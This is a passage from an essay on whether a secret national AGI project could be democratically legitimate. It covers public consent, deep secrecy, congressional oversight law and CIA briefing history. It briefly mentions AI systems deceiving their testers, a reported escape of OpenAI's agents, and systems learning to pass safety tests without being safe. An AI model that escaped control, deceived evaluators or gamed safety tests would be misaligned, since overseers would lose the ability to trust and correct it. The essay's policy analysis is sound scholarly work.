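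He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, after hearing from a wider range of critics. This is an important limit, because being able to see and criticize a project is not enough for citizens to have authorized it, and they would also need a way to stop it.

### The demand for public consent

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a statement whose signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, so support for the ban is not limited to one political side.

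Public consent is a separate condition in this statement. Even if every scientist came to think superintelligence safe, the ban would still apply until the public agreed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's cofounder Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it more narrowly as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which covers only the scientific condition.

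The statement also does not specify whether the public should express "buy-in" through an election, a referendum, an act of Congress or opinion polls. Polls would be the easiest to arrange, but they measure only acceptance. A government that developed superintelligence in secret could not meet the condition by any of these methods.

The argument for public deliberation is that transformative AI would change more than an ordinary election gives officials a mandate to change. Voters elect officials to handle the ordinary business of government and can vote them out if they do it badly. Few voters have a new economy and a new military order in mind when they choose a president, and these changes might make it harder for them to remove one. When he announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers, Senator Sanders demanded "serious public debate and democratic oversight" of decisions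 that would reshape the economy and democracy (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

A national AGI project would begin with a deliberate choice by a small number of people, who could ask the public first. One might object that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, but it grew out of countless separate decisions, so no official could have approved or rejected it.

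### Foreigners and future generations

A debate among Americans would still leave out most of the people an American project would affect. When Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence, he said that "people throughout the world", as well as Americans, must determine the future of AI. His remark reflects political theorists' all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. An American AGI could put programmers in India out of work or make Denmark's defenses useless, so under this principle Indians and Danes should have a say in the project.

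Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it goes further than most of its supporters want. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so nearly everyone in the world would be entitled to a vote on nearly everything. A narrower rule gives a say only to the people a decision binds, as a law binds residents. Gutmann and Thompson usually write of reasons owed to the people a decision binds, which gives foreigners a weaker claim. This rule works well for a country's tax policy but badly for a project that seeks overwhelming military superiority, because a country that can no longer defend itself may have to obey the United States even though no American law applies to it.

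John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot partly because he thought voters owed an account of their choices even to people without a vote, such as the women of his time. Publicity could give foreigners a similar account of an American AGI project. They would have no vote on the project, but they could criticize it and their governments could bargain over it, neither of which would be possible if it were a well-kept secret.

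Future generations cannot vote on today's decisions or criticize them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who speaks for them, but anyone in that role has to guess what they would want. Leaving them able to change course may help them more. Gutmann and Thompson insist on keeping decisions open to revision, partly because today's judgment may prove wrong. If an AGI project locked in a political order, people born later would lose the chance to change it, even if a large majority of today's citizens had voted for the project after a long debate.

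An allied project would reduce the number of foreigners left out. Aschenbrenner proposes one version, an alliance of democracies. But a secret agreement between leaders would include more governments without informing their citizens. Even a project of all the NATO countries would represent only about an eighth of the world's population.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI and that individuals, funds and governments in any country be able to own shares in them. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies' safety and security but promise not to nationalize them or impose special punitive taxes. In Bostrom's example of a single company, one country's investors might own at most 20%, and data centers in several countries would make the company harder to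 seize. Shares would carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the ordinary shares, but those with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of the world's people hold equal stakes in a project and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, so shares would be distributed slightly less unequally.

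That small difference is in share ownership, and votes could be much more concentrated if some shares carried 1,000 votes each. Shareholders also buy their votes, whereas Americans get one each in elections however poor they are, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. He thinks a United Nations project would be more inclusive but too slow, and hard to secure with staff from nearly 200 countries.

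His model is more convincing as a way to share profits than as a way to obtain consent. A company with public shareholders has to disclose more than a classified project would, but its investors do not normally see research results or debate whether the research should continue.

### Time, ignorance and the race

Bostrom also raises a problem for public deliberation, which is that governments will not have time to draft and review rules for each new situation if AI improves very quickly. He compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgment. The comparison is fair for decisions that officials must make within days, but a legislature can debate whether to go to war, and under whose command, before the campaign starts. Gutmann and Thompson likewise accept executive orders and even secret operations, provided that officials justify using them at some point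 in a deliberative process. The public argument over invading Iraq lasted about five months, whereas Americans have already had two and a half years since Aschenbrenner's forecast to discuss whether they want a government project.

A second objection is that voters know too little about AI to decide anything. Mill answered that officials who must explain themselves to an ignorant public still have to work out what to say, and may find that they have no good reason for their decision. Luban adds that voters' ignorance supports secrecy only if their leaders know better, which depends on how a country selects them.

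Gutmann and Thompson describe a case in which experts needed correcting. In the early 1990s, an Oregon commission ranked several hundred medical treatments, mainly by costs and benefits, to decide what the state would pay for under Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people. Capping a tooth ranked much higher than removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, and legislators later increased the budget. The residents knew less medicine than the experts, but they could see that the ranking was indefensible. The process was far from perfect, since the poor people who depended on the program were largely absent. In the case of AI, few people could judge the technical evidence on whether a system is deceiving its testers, but they could judge how large a risk of disaster is worth taking, and for what benefit.

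But publicity can make discussion worse. James Madison thought that the delegates who wrote the US Constitution changed their minds more freely because they met in secret. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to their own interests more in public than in private, the opposite of what advocates of publicity would expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise proposed by the social theorist Jon Elster, in which committees talk privately and then defend their proposals in an open assembly. An AGI project's safety board could work the same way. Citizens' assemblies, which give ordinary people time to study a subject, might also help.

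A third objection is that news of an American breakthrough would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not Americans do. He may be too confident, since a rival might still have room to speed up. But American leaders already discuss the contest openly. In September 2026, Trump said publicly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Hiding a project from Americans would not undo that message. It could also make a slowdown harder to negotiate, since two governments cannot easily agree to limit or inspect projects that they deny having.

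### The debate over a ban on superintelligence

A bill before Congress addresses whether anyone should build such systems. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover AGI too. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad.

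Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One of them, an OpenAI safety researcher, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

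In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacked the bill's wording. The bill forbids any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Because the sponsors had said that existing models can automate such research, the magazine concluded that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories already have. It also pointed out that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI designs better AI. Casar had suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only that process, and thought some Republicans might support the narrower bill. When asked how it would work, he referred back to the original bill.

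This debate falls well short of what Gutmann and Thompson hope for. Some of it consists of slogans, and Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Sanders wants election candidates to take up the issue, which would at least give voters a way to influence the result. Still, critics could read the bill and find a serious problem with it before it became law.

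The bill and the later proposal also depended on information from outside the government. Sanders cited the escape of OpenAI's agents when he announced the ban. Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement a day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If those systems had belonged to a classified project, officials could have kept the escape and the acceleration secret, and most members of Congress might not have known there was anything to debate.

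## The view that secrecy is acceptable when the public sets its rules

Citizens can sensibly agree not to know certain things. Jurors deliberate in private, for example, but the law on how courts pick them and what they may decide is public, and legislators can change it. Some political theorists want government secrecy to work in a similar way. Officials could then keep much of an AGI project secret, but only under rules that citizens had debated openly and could revise.

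### Thompson's dilemma

The dilemma behind this view comes from Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing and why. Yet some policies that citizens might well approve of, like surprise police raids, stop working once people know about them. Thompson likened the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more precisely one knows a particle's position, the less precisely one can know its momentum. If a police chief asks a city's residents to approve a plan to place an officer inside a gang, the gang will hear about it too, but without asking, she doesn't have their approval. She could assume that the residents would say yes, and she may be right, but she would be judging her own plan.

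Thompson's solution is second-order publicity, or open debate about the rules for secrecy. As Mokrosinska (2018) explains in *Why states have no right to privacy*, he thinks officials must admit that they are keeping secrets of a certain kind, justify them in terms of general policy, and disclose how they adopt and carry out secret policies. The residents could then argue about whether the police should work undercover at all, against which crimes and with whose approval, while the chief kept the officer's name secret. Unlike the hypothetical reading of Kant's principle, Thompson's solution requires officials to publish the rule and hear objections.

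He also observed that some of the best reasons for secrecy are also reasons for openness. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, turns this remark into an argument about law. People disagree about which government information they are entitled to, so a legislature has to specify it, and this also specifies what officials may withhold. In one case she discusses, Serbia's intelligence agency refused to give information to a Belgrade nonprofit even after the Serbian Information Commissioner had ordered its release. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the agency's refusal to obey the commissioner had violated the right to receive information. The judges in effect enforced a limit that Serbia had set for itself, which they could do only because the nonprofit knew enough to ask for the information.

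Thompson concedes that people who judge a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. Voters might approve of testing AI systems for hacking ability without expecting the project to test one on a real company's network.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Second-order publicity works only if citizens know that there is a secret. In *Legal Secrets* (1988), a book mostly about disputes between private parties, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele calls a secret shallow if the person it is kept from knows that it exists, and deep if she does not. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her last week but not what anyone said, the secret is shallow, and she can decide whether to try to find out more. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she cannot make that decision. Scheppele thought that the law should forbid deep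 secrets unless there were compelling reasons to allow them.

Gutmann and Thompson applied the distinction to governments in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Citizens who know that a secret exists can challenge the officials who keep it and demand its release, but those who do not know are at the officials' mercy. The book's examples of deep secrets include the US government's radiation experiments on people during the Second World War.

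In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) finds this division too simple for a government, where officials can keep secrets from other agencies and the other two branches as well as from the public. A program can be a deep secret to the public, a shallow one to Congress and no secret within the agency that runs it. Its depth also depends on how one describes it. The atomic bomb was a shallow secret if described as a weapons program, since everyone expected the government to be developing new weapons during the war, but a deep one if described as a nuclear program, which hardly anyone outside could have anticipated. Pozen calls this the problem of specification and does not claim to solve it. As a rough guide, he asks whether what people already knew gave them real notice of what officials were hiding.

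He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know that there is a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they know it. His example is an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The plot is deepest when only the agency's leaders and a few people at the White House know of it, and it becomes shallower as more people learn that something is going on. Telling ten more CIA officers would change little, but a few Justice Department lawyers might try to stop the plot, because assassination is illegal and their job is to enforce the law. People who know only that the CIA is planning something abroad can do less than people who know roughly what it is and how to find out more. If the public learns of the plot the day after the killing, Pozen still counts it as a deep secret, because nobody outside could have influenced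 the decision.

### Why voters cannot authorize a deep secret

Pozen describes legitimate secrecy in three stages. At Time One, citizens openly choose what kinds of information officials may hide. At Time Two, officials act in secret under those rules, and citizens may not know whether they would approve. At Time Three, citizens learn what happened and judge it. Congress might, for example, let an AGI project conceal its training methods for five years and then require it to publish them. If officials follow the rules and face review afterwards, Pozen considers the secrecy a victory for democracy, not merely a concession to necessity.

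The first stage fails for deep secrets, because people cannot choose rules for activities they have no way of imagining. Officials can't solve this by guessing what the public would want, since they could test the guess only by telling more people, which would make the secret shallower. Pozen concludes that even a popular vote to let the president keep deep secrets would not make them legitimate. He compares such a vote to a vote to give up the right to vote.

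One could object that people often hand over control of things they do not understand. A patient under anesthesia, for example, does not know what the surgeon will find or decide. But she knows she is having an operation, and she can ask about it afterward. A closer comparison would be a patient who agreed to let doctors do anything to her at any time without ever telling her.

Pozen accepts that deep secrecy can be useful. He imagines that the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovers a new virus and says nothing at first, to avoid a panic. Its scientists are the best judges of how dangerous the virus might be, but they have no special skill at deciding whether people should risk a panic for the chance to protect themselves. Researchers at an AGI laboratory who hid an alarming test result would be in the same position.

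He finds no democratic justification for deep secrets, even when they are the lesser evil, but offers rules of thumb for when they are less objectionable. Officials should have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue narrow and uncontroversial aims, have reason to expect severe harm from disclosure, and reveal what they did as fully and quickly as they can. A hidden AGI project might meet several of these conditions, but its aims would be neither narrow nor uncontroversial.

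### What Pozen would have officials disclose

Existing transparency laws do little about deep secrets. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the request must describe them reasonably well, and nobody can describe records they do not suspect exist. Lawsuits have much the same weakness. Pozen therefore prefers laws that make officials disclose information before anyone asks.

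Under such laws, the executive branch would publish the types of secret activity it carries out, along with its reasons, procedures and legal authority. It would not have to publish the content of particular operations, though members of Congress could see more than the public. Pozen also wants officials to report how they interpret the law, because a president's view of his legal powers is a good guide to what he will do. He cites a proposal that the president publish a notice whenever he waives or changes a published executive order. A more ambitious plan would follow Sweden, where government departments list their documents in an official register. Officials could still withhold documents, but outsiders would have some idea of what each department was doing.

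When officials cannot safely tell the public in advance, Pozen wants them to consult Congress. If they cannot do that, they should consult other agencies or, failing that, a wider range of people in their own. An agency can also set up a "red team" of staff assigned to argue against the prevailing view. But he thinks consultation inside the executive branch can never provide as much democratic legitimacy as consultation with Congress. He would also strengthen the existing briefings for the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who hear about the most sensitive covert actions.

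Pozen admits that Congress cannot list in advance everything voters will later want to know. Officials may also ignore the reporting laws, and outsiders may never find out. But ignoring those laws is illegal, which gives Congress and the courts stronger grounds to act if they discover it.

### Three imagined AGI projects

Rough scores make Pozen's measures easier to apply, though he gives no numerical scale. The table scores three possible American projects from 0 (very shallow) to 3 (very deep). The president pays for the first out of secret defense funds and tells only his closest advisers, the agency in charge and the contractors. He announces the second but classifies nearly all of its work, and two congressional committees receive closed briefings. Congress creates the third by law after an open debate. That project publishes its aims, budget and safety rules, and outside inspectors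 check that it follows them, but it keeps its model weights and training methods secret.

| Measure | Unknown project | Acknowledged project with classified work | Project that publishes its aims, budget and safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people know there is a secret | 3: a few thousand | 0: everyone | 0: everyone |
| What sorts of people know enough to challenge it | 2: the White House, one agency and the contractors | 1: also two committees of Congress | 0: also the rest of Congress, outside experts and voters |
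| How much outsiders know | 3: nothing | 2: that it exists and roughly what it is for | 1: most things except weights, methods and security details |
| When outsiders know | 3: after AGI is in use | 2: its existence at the start, its decisions years later | 0: its aims and rules before work begins |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 1 |

The project that the public doesn't know about would fail Pozen's test even if voters had once told the president to do whatever it took to win the AI race. The project with published rules is the kind of secret he thinks citizens can authorize. Publishing the rules would also reduce security only slightly, since the project would still guard its weights and methods.

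The acknowledged project is harder to judge. Voters could elect candidates who promised to close it or open it up, which they could not do with a project they had never heard of. But they could not tell whether it was safe, who commanded it or whether it was close to succeeding. Its total of 5 is therefore somewhat too high, since much of the improvement comes from the public knowing only that the project exists.

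### A hidden decision inside a public project

The table also scores whole projects, and officials could announce a project while hiding the most important decision in it. The leaders of the acknowledged project might decide that the finished system will obey the president alone, without the legal review that ordinary military orders go through. If thirty people, all loyal to the president, know of this and everyone else finds out only when the system is running, the decision scores 12, which makes it a deeper secret than the project that nobody had heard of.

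Something similar happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The public knew that the United States was fighting terrorism, and Vice President Dick Cheney said on television five days later that the government would have to work on "the dark side". Few people could have guessed from this remark that the CIA would hold prisoners in secret jails abroad. The Washington Post revealed the jails in late 2005, perhaps four years after the CIA set them up. Poland's government refused to confirm or deny that it hosted any. Mokrosinska's essay for the Blog of the APA recounts that cooperation between Polish and American intelligence fell under one of NATO's classification levels. People could know that this level existed without suspecting that it covered a prison.

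A law could reduce this risk by listing decisions as well as subjects. It could require the project to announce, without technical details, that it had started to train a system above a certain size, changed who could give orders or overruled its safety board. Sometimes even the announcement would help a rival, and officials would want to refuse to confirm or deny the decision. American agencies occasionally answer requests for records this way, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a public could accept a rule permitting such answers if it had discussed the grounds for them and there were checks on their use. Such a rule seems reasonable for the size of a training run. If it also covered changes in who could give orders, officials could use it to restore the deep secrecy that the law was meant to prevent.

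### When the rules are secret too

Citizens can't set the rules for secrecy if officials hide those rules. *Secret Law* (Manes 2018) shows that American officials have repeatedly done this since 2001. The government concealed the standards for putting people on the No-Fly List and the legal rules under which it killed terrorism suspects, including a US citizen in 2011. From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret, approved the mass collection of telephone records based on a new and aggressive reading of a statute. The statute was public, but the public did not learn how the court had interpreted it until Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Manes observes that people accept that a judge may seal a particular search warrant, but would not accept secret law on when the police may search a home.

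Congress has also made secret law. Manes regards a 2015 account by the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill as the most authoritative on legislation that Congress passes and keeps from the public. He also cites a 2016 report by Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, on secret Justice Department opinions that bind the executive branch.

Pozen doubts that secret laws are often very deep secrets. Officials have to tell the people who enforce a law what is in it, so a fair number of people will know. He is probably right, but a secret interpretation can do harm that his four measures do not capture well. Suppose Congress forbids an AGI project to "deploy" any system that fails its safety tests, and a classified legal opinion then concludes that using a system inside the government is not deployment. Voters would believe they had set a limit and see no need to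 ask for another.

Manes judges a secret law by how strongly it affects the public, how new and unforeseeable it is, how much detail officials disclose, how long the secrecy will last, and how deep it is. The imagined opinion would do badly on at least the first two criteria. He proposes, among other reforms, a ban on secrecy about the scope of secret law, so that people would at least know which matters it governs.

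Some rules have to stay partly secret because people could use the details to get around them. An AGI project might withhold the exact questions in its safety tests, since a system trained on published copies could learn to pass without being safe. But that would not justify hiding which test results would stop the work.

The public may not have set a rule even if it can read it. Most American classification rules are in an executive order, which anyone can read but a president can rewrite without asking Congress. The government has not even published the details of its 2026 framework for reviewing AI models. An act of Congress would give voters' representatives a real part in writing the rules.

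### Whether authority can cover what citizens never see

Even under the best rules, citizens would still pay for decisions whose content they did not know, and live with the results. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks this undermines a government's right to rule, because people can neither agree nor disagree with something they know nothing about. Mokrosinska replies that political authority does not depend on the content of decisions. When a legitimate government sets a speed limit of 50, drivers must obey it because the government has the right to decide, even if 55 would have been better. Citizens authorize officials to make decisions within certain limits and do not approve each one. She therefore thinks officials have the same authority whether or not citizens can see the decision.

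On this argument, secret policies can have authority without second-order publicity, although Mokrosinska thinks such publicity helps citizens hold officials to account. She also answers the objection that nobody can follow a secret command by arguing that an instruction to spies has to guide only the spies, so only they need to know it.

Her defense does not cover deep secrets. When officials classify a document, they tell citizens not to look for it or reveal it, and citizens cannot follow an instruction they never received. They also cannot demand an explanation of a program they do not suspect exists. She therefore considers the Manhattan Project undemocratic even if it was necessary, just as breaking into a car to take an accident victim to the hospital is still a break-in.

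The argument is more convincing for routine decisions than for the largest ones. It draws partly on cases in which people need a common rule more than they need any particular rule, such as which side of the road to drive on. The decision to build AGI is different because building it and not building it lead to very different futures. Mokrosinska also accepts that a government has no right to adopt some policies, whatever procedure it follows, and that citizens may restrict the areas in which officials can act secretly. Somebody therefore has to examine the content of a secret decision to find out whether it falls within those limits.

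Mokrosinska would rely on later disclosure and on oversight committees. Disclosure usually comes too late to change anything, so her proposal depends mostly on the committees. She wants them to include opposition members, and she cites Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee. She acknowledges that the committees usually depend for information on the agencies they supervise, and that they also work in secret, so citizens cannot easily tell whether they are doing their job well.

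## Whether cleared members of Congress can consent for the public

Under delegated oversight, elected representatives examine a secret program on behalf of citizens who are not allowed to see it. If it works, an AGI project could stay closed to the public and still answer to people the public chose. Mokrosinska relies on such oversight when she defends the authority of secret policies, and so does Aschenbrenner when he expects Congress to provide checks and balances on such a project.

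### The argument for delegation

Voters already leave most policy decisions to their representatives. Few Americans read the annual defense bill, but people do not usually think it lacks authority for that reason. A defender of closed hearings can argue that secrecy extends this arrangement only slightly, since a voter who would never have read about a weapon loses little if the law bars her from doing so. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, because their office entitles them to see classified material.

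Few voters read the defense bill, but reporters, rival candidates and interest groups do, and they warn the public when they find something bad in it. Cleared members of Congress get no such help in overseeing a secret program, which weakens the comparison with ordinary bills. They can act for the public only if officials give them accurate information and they have the expertise to understand it and the power to stop what they object to. Voters also need some way to tell whether their representatives are doing the job.

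### What the law gives the Gang of Eight

The best-known rules for telling Congress secrets are those for covert action. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires a president who wants to authorize a covert action to issue a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute. Normally the president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts.

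The president may tell fewer people if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". He then reports to the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. This group, known as the Gang of Eight, has four members from each party. He must explain in writing why he is leaving out the other committee members and give them a general description of what he is withholding. After 180 days he must either give both full committees access to the finding or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The section does not limit how many times he may send a new statement, so the restriction could last for years.

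He can also tell nobody in advance. In that case he must fully inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

The statute does not address whether the eight may take notes or consult their staff, and in practice they have had little freedom to do either. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* cites critics who complain that members cannot take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss what they heard with colleagues on the committee. Congressional participants said that whatever rules existed came from the executive branch. The sponsors of the 1980 law had instead expected the eight to decide for themselves when to tell the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write, but the committees do not appear to have written any.

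Senator John D. Rockefeller IV described the effect in July 2003, after a similarly restricted briefing on a National Security Agency surveillance program. He told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was. He felt unable to evaluate the program fully, much less endorse it.

Members who object to a covert action cannot veto it. In 1980, Senator Howard Baker added a provision that Congress does not have to approve a covert action before it starts. The eight can tell the president that they disagree, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some observers think an administration would hesitate to go ahead over their objections. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. The eight could also urge the committees not to refill it,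 but they would first have to tell the committees what the money was for.

A president who informs the Gang of Eight meets a legal duty to give notice, but nobody in Congress has necessarily consented.

### The rules that would apply to an AGI project

Section 3093 would cover very little of an AGI project. It defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role, and it excludes traditional military activities. Building an AGI system in Nevada would not qualify, though secretly using it to sabotage a Chinese data center might.

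A classified domestic project would more likely be a special access program, which restricts access more tightly than its classification level normally requires. The statute that governs how Congress learns of such a program depends on who runs it.

| Who runs the project | Who in Congress must hear of it | Who gets the details if officials restrict them |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers | The chair and senior minority member of each committee |
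| Energy Department, outside its nuclear weapons agency | Party leaders, the committees that handle the department's laws and budget, and each chamber's general oversight committee | The same people |
| An office outside the ordinary departments and spy agencies, such as one in the White House | The Speaker, the House minority leader and the two Senate party leaders | The same four |

The U.S. Code requires the Defense Department to notify the committees and then wait 30 days before starting a program. It also requires annual reports that briefly describe each program, its milestones and its cost, although according to a note to the section, this duty was due to end in December 2021. If the secretary of defense decides that including an item in a report would harm national security, he can leave it out and give it only to the chairs and senior minority members. People in the field call programs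 handled this way waived programs. At most 12 members of Congress would receive the details, counting those on the two defense appropriations subcommittees. The secretary's waiver power covers the contents of reports but does not, on its face, cover the 30-day notice.

Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency also reports to the defense committees. The rest of the department reports to the widest group. If a department head uses a waiver to leave information out of a report, the Code still requires giving that information to the same leaders and committees.

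The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, enacted in 2022, applies to secret programs anywhere in the government that these rules miss, "including one established at the direction of the President". Without it, a president might not have had to tell anyone about such a program. An office that runs one must notify four party leaders, wait 30 days and brief them before it spends any money. But the leaders also have to run their parties, and the law doesn't give them technical staff or require them to pass on what they learn.

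A president could therefore limit how many members of Congress know about an AGI project by choosing where to put it. The cost would constrain this, since Aschenbrenner expects a project to need trillions of dollars, which only Congress could provide. But Roosevelt's officials got the money for the atomic bomb with the help of a few congressional leaders, so an appropriation does not prove that the members who voted for it knew what it would buy.

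### The CIA's interrogation briefings

The most detailed public account of how closed briefings work in practice is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff spent almost four years reading more than six million pages of CIA records.

On September 17, 2001, President Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans, but his order did not mention interrogation. On August 1, 2002, the Justice Department approved ten coercive techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first detainee. The CIA told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about the techniques that September, after it had used them. Bob Graham, the chairman, asked for more information that year and did not get it. CIA staff remarked in internal messages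 that he would leave the committee in January. Rockefeller, who became vice chairman, tried to investigate the program, and in 2006 the CIA refused to give the full committee the documents he wanted.

The other members of the committee first heard about the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day Bush acknowledged the program in a speech. By then 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. Some journalists had learned of the program before most of the committee did, because CIA officials had given them selected classified information to win public support. "We either get out and sell, or we get hammered," the deputy director of the agency's Counterterrorism Center wrote to a colleague in 2005. He feared that Congress would read critical coverage and cut the agency's powers and budget.

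The briefings were also inaccurate. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee when it published the study, described the September 2006 briefing in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). She said Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as minimally harmful. According to CIA records, officers slammed detainees against walls and kept them awake for up to 180 hours. The records described the waterboarding of one prisoner as a "series of near drownings".

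In December 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the New York Times that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. CIA Director Michael Hayden testified that this was acceptable partly because Congress had never asked to see the tapes. Senator Dianne Feinstein pointed out that the committee had not known they existed. Hayden offered the committee written records of the interrogations instead, and what its staff found in them led the committee to vote 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

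Congress tried to stop the CIA's interrogation program once enough members knew about it. In February 2008 it passed a bill limiting the agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. President Bush vetoed the bill, and the program formally ended only when President Obama banned it in January 2009.

In a June 2013 reply, the CIA (2014) denied resisting oversight or deliberately misleading Congress. It conceded that officers had made a "limited number" of inaccurate or imprecise statements, which it said should never have happened. It also objected, correctly, that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had interviewed no participants. A criminal investigation was under way at the time, and the committee used transcripts of earlier interviews instead. The committee's Republican members wrote a long dissent arguing that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence.

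The dispute over intelligence matters for part of the case against the CIA, since many of the alleged misstatements were claims that the techniques worked. It does not change when members learned of the program. The CIA's evidence that it had been open included sending two critical inspector general's reports to the committee's chairman and vice chairman, but this did not inform the other members. One can reject the charge of deliberate deception and still conclude that most of the committee could not have consented to a program that was nearly over when they first heard about it.

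The CIA left other overseers uninformed too. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, CIA records showed no briefing of the president on the specific techniques before April 2006. At the White House's direction, Secretary of State Colin Powell was not briefed until September 2003; a CIA email from that July reported a fear that he would "blow his stack" if he found out. Even a president may therefore be a poor source of information for Congress about an AGI project, because the people who run it can mislead the president too.

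### The raid on Venezuela

The CIA case is old, and Congress tightened the law on covert action in 2010. But a dispute in January 2026 suggests that notice to Congress still depends heavily on what the administration chooses to disclose.

In early November 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers in a classified briefing that the United States lacked the legal authority to invade Venezuela and oust its president, Nicolás Maduro, according to two people who were there. Hours later the Senate narrowly rejected a bill to block an attack. On January 3, American forces raided Caracas and captured Maduro, and Rubio said officials had planned the operation for months. The administration sent key members of Congress a short notice late that morning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026) reports these details and quotes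 Representative Gregory Meeks as saying that Rubio "absolutely lied to Congress".

Rubio answered that lawmakers had asked about an invasion, but that the raid was a law enforcement operation with military support. Representative Adam Smith said that he had asked more broadly whether the military buildup would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory, and that Rubio had said no. The public cannot check either man's account, because the briefing was classified. No one can know whether the briefing decided the vote, but Senator Susan Collins, a Republican who had considered supporting the bill and then opposed it, said after the raid that Congress should have heard about it earlier.

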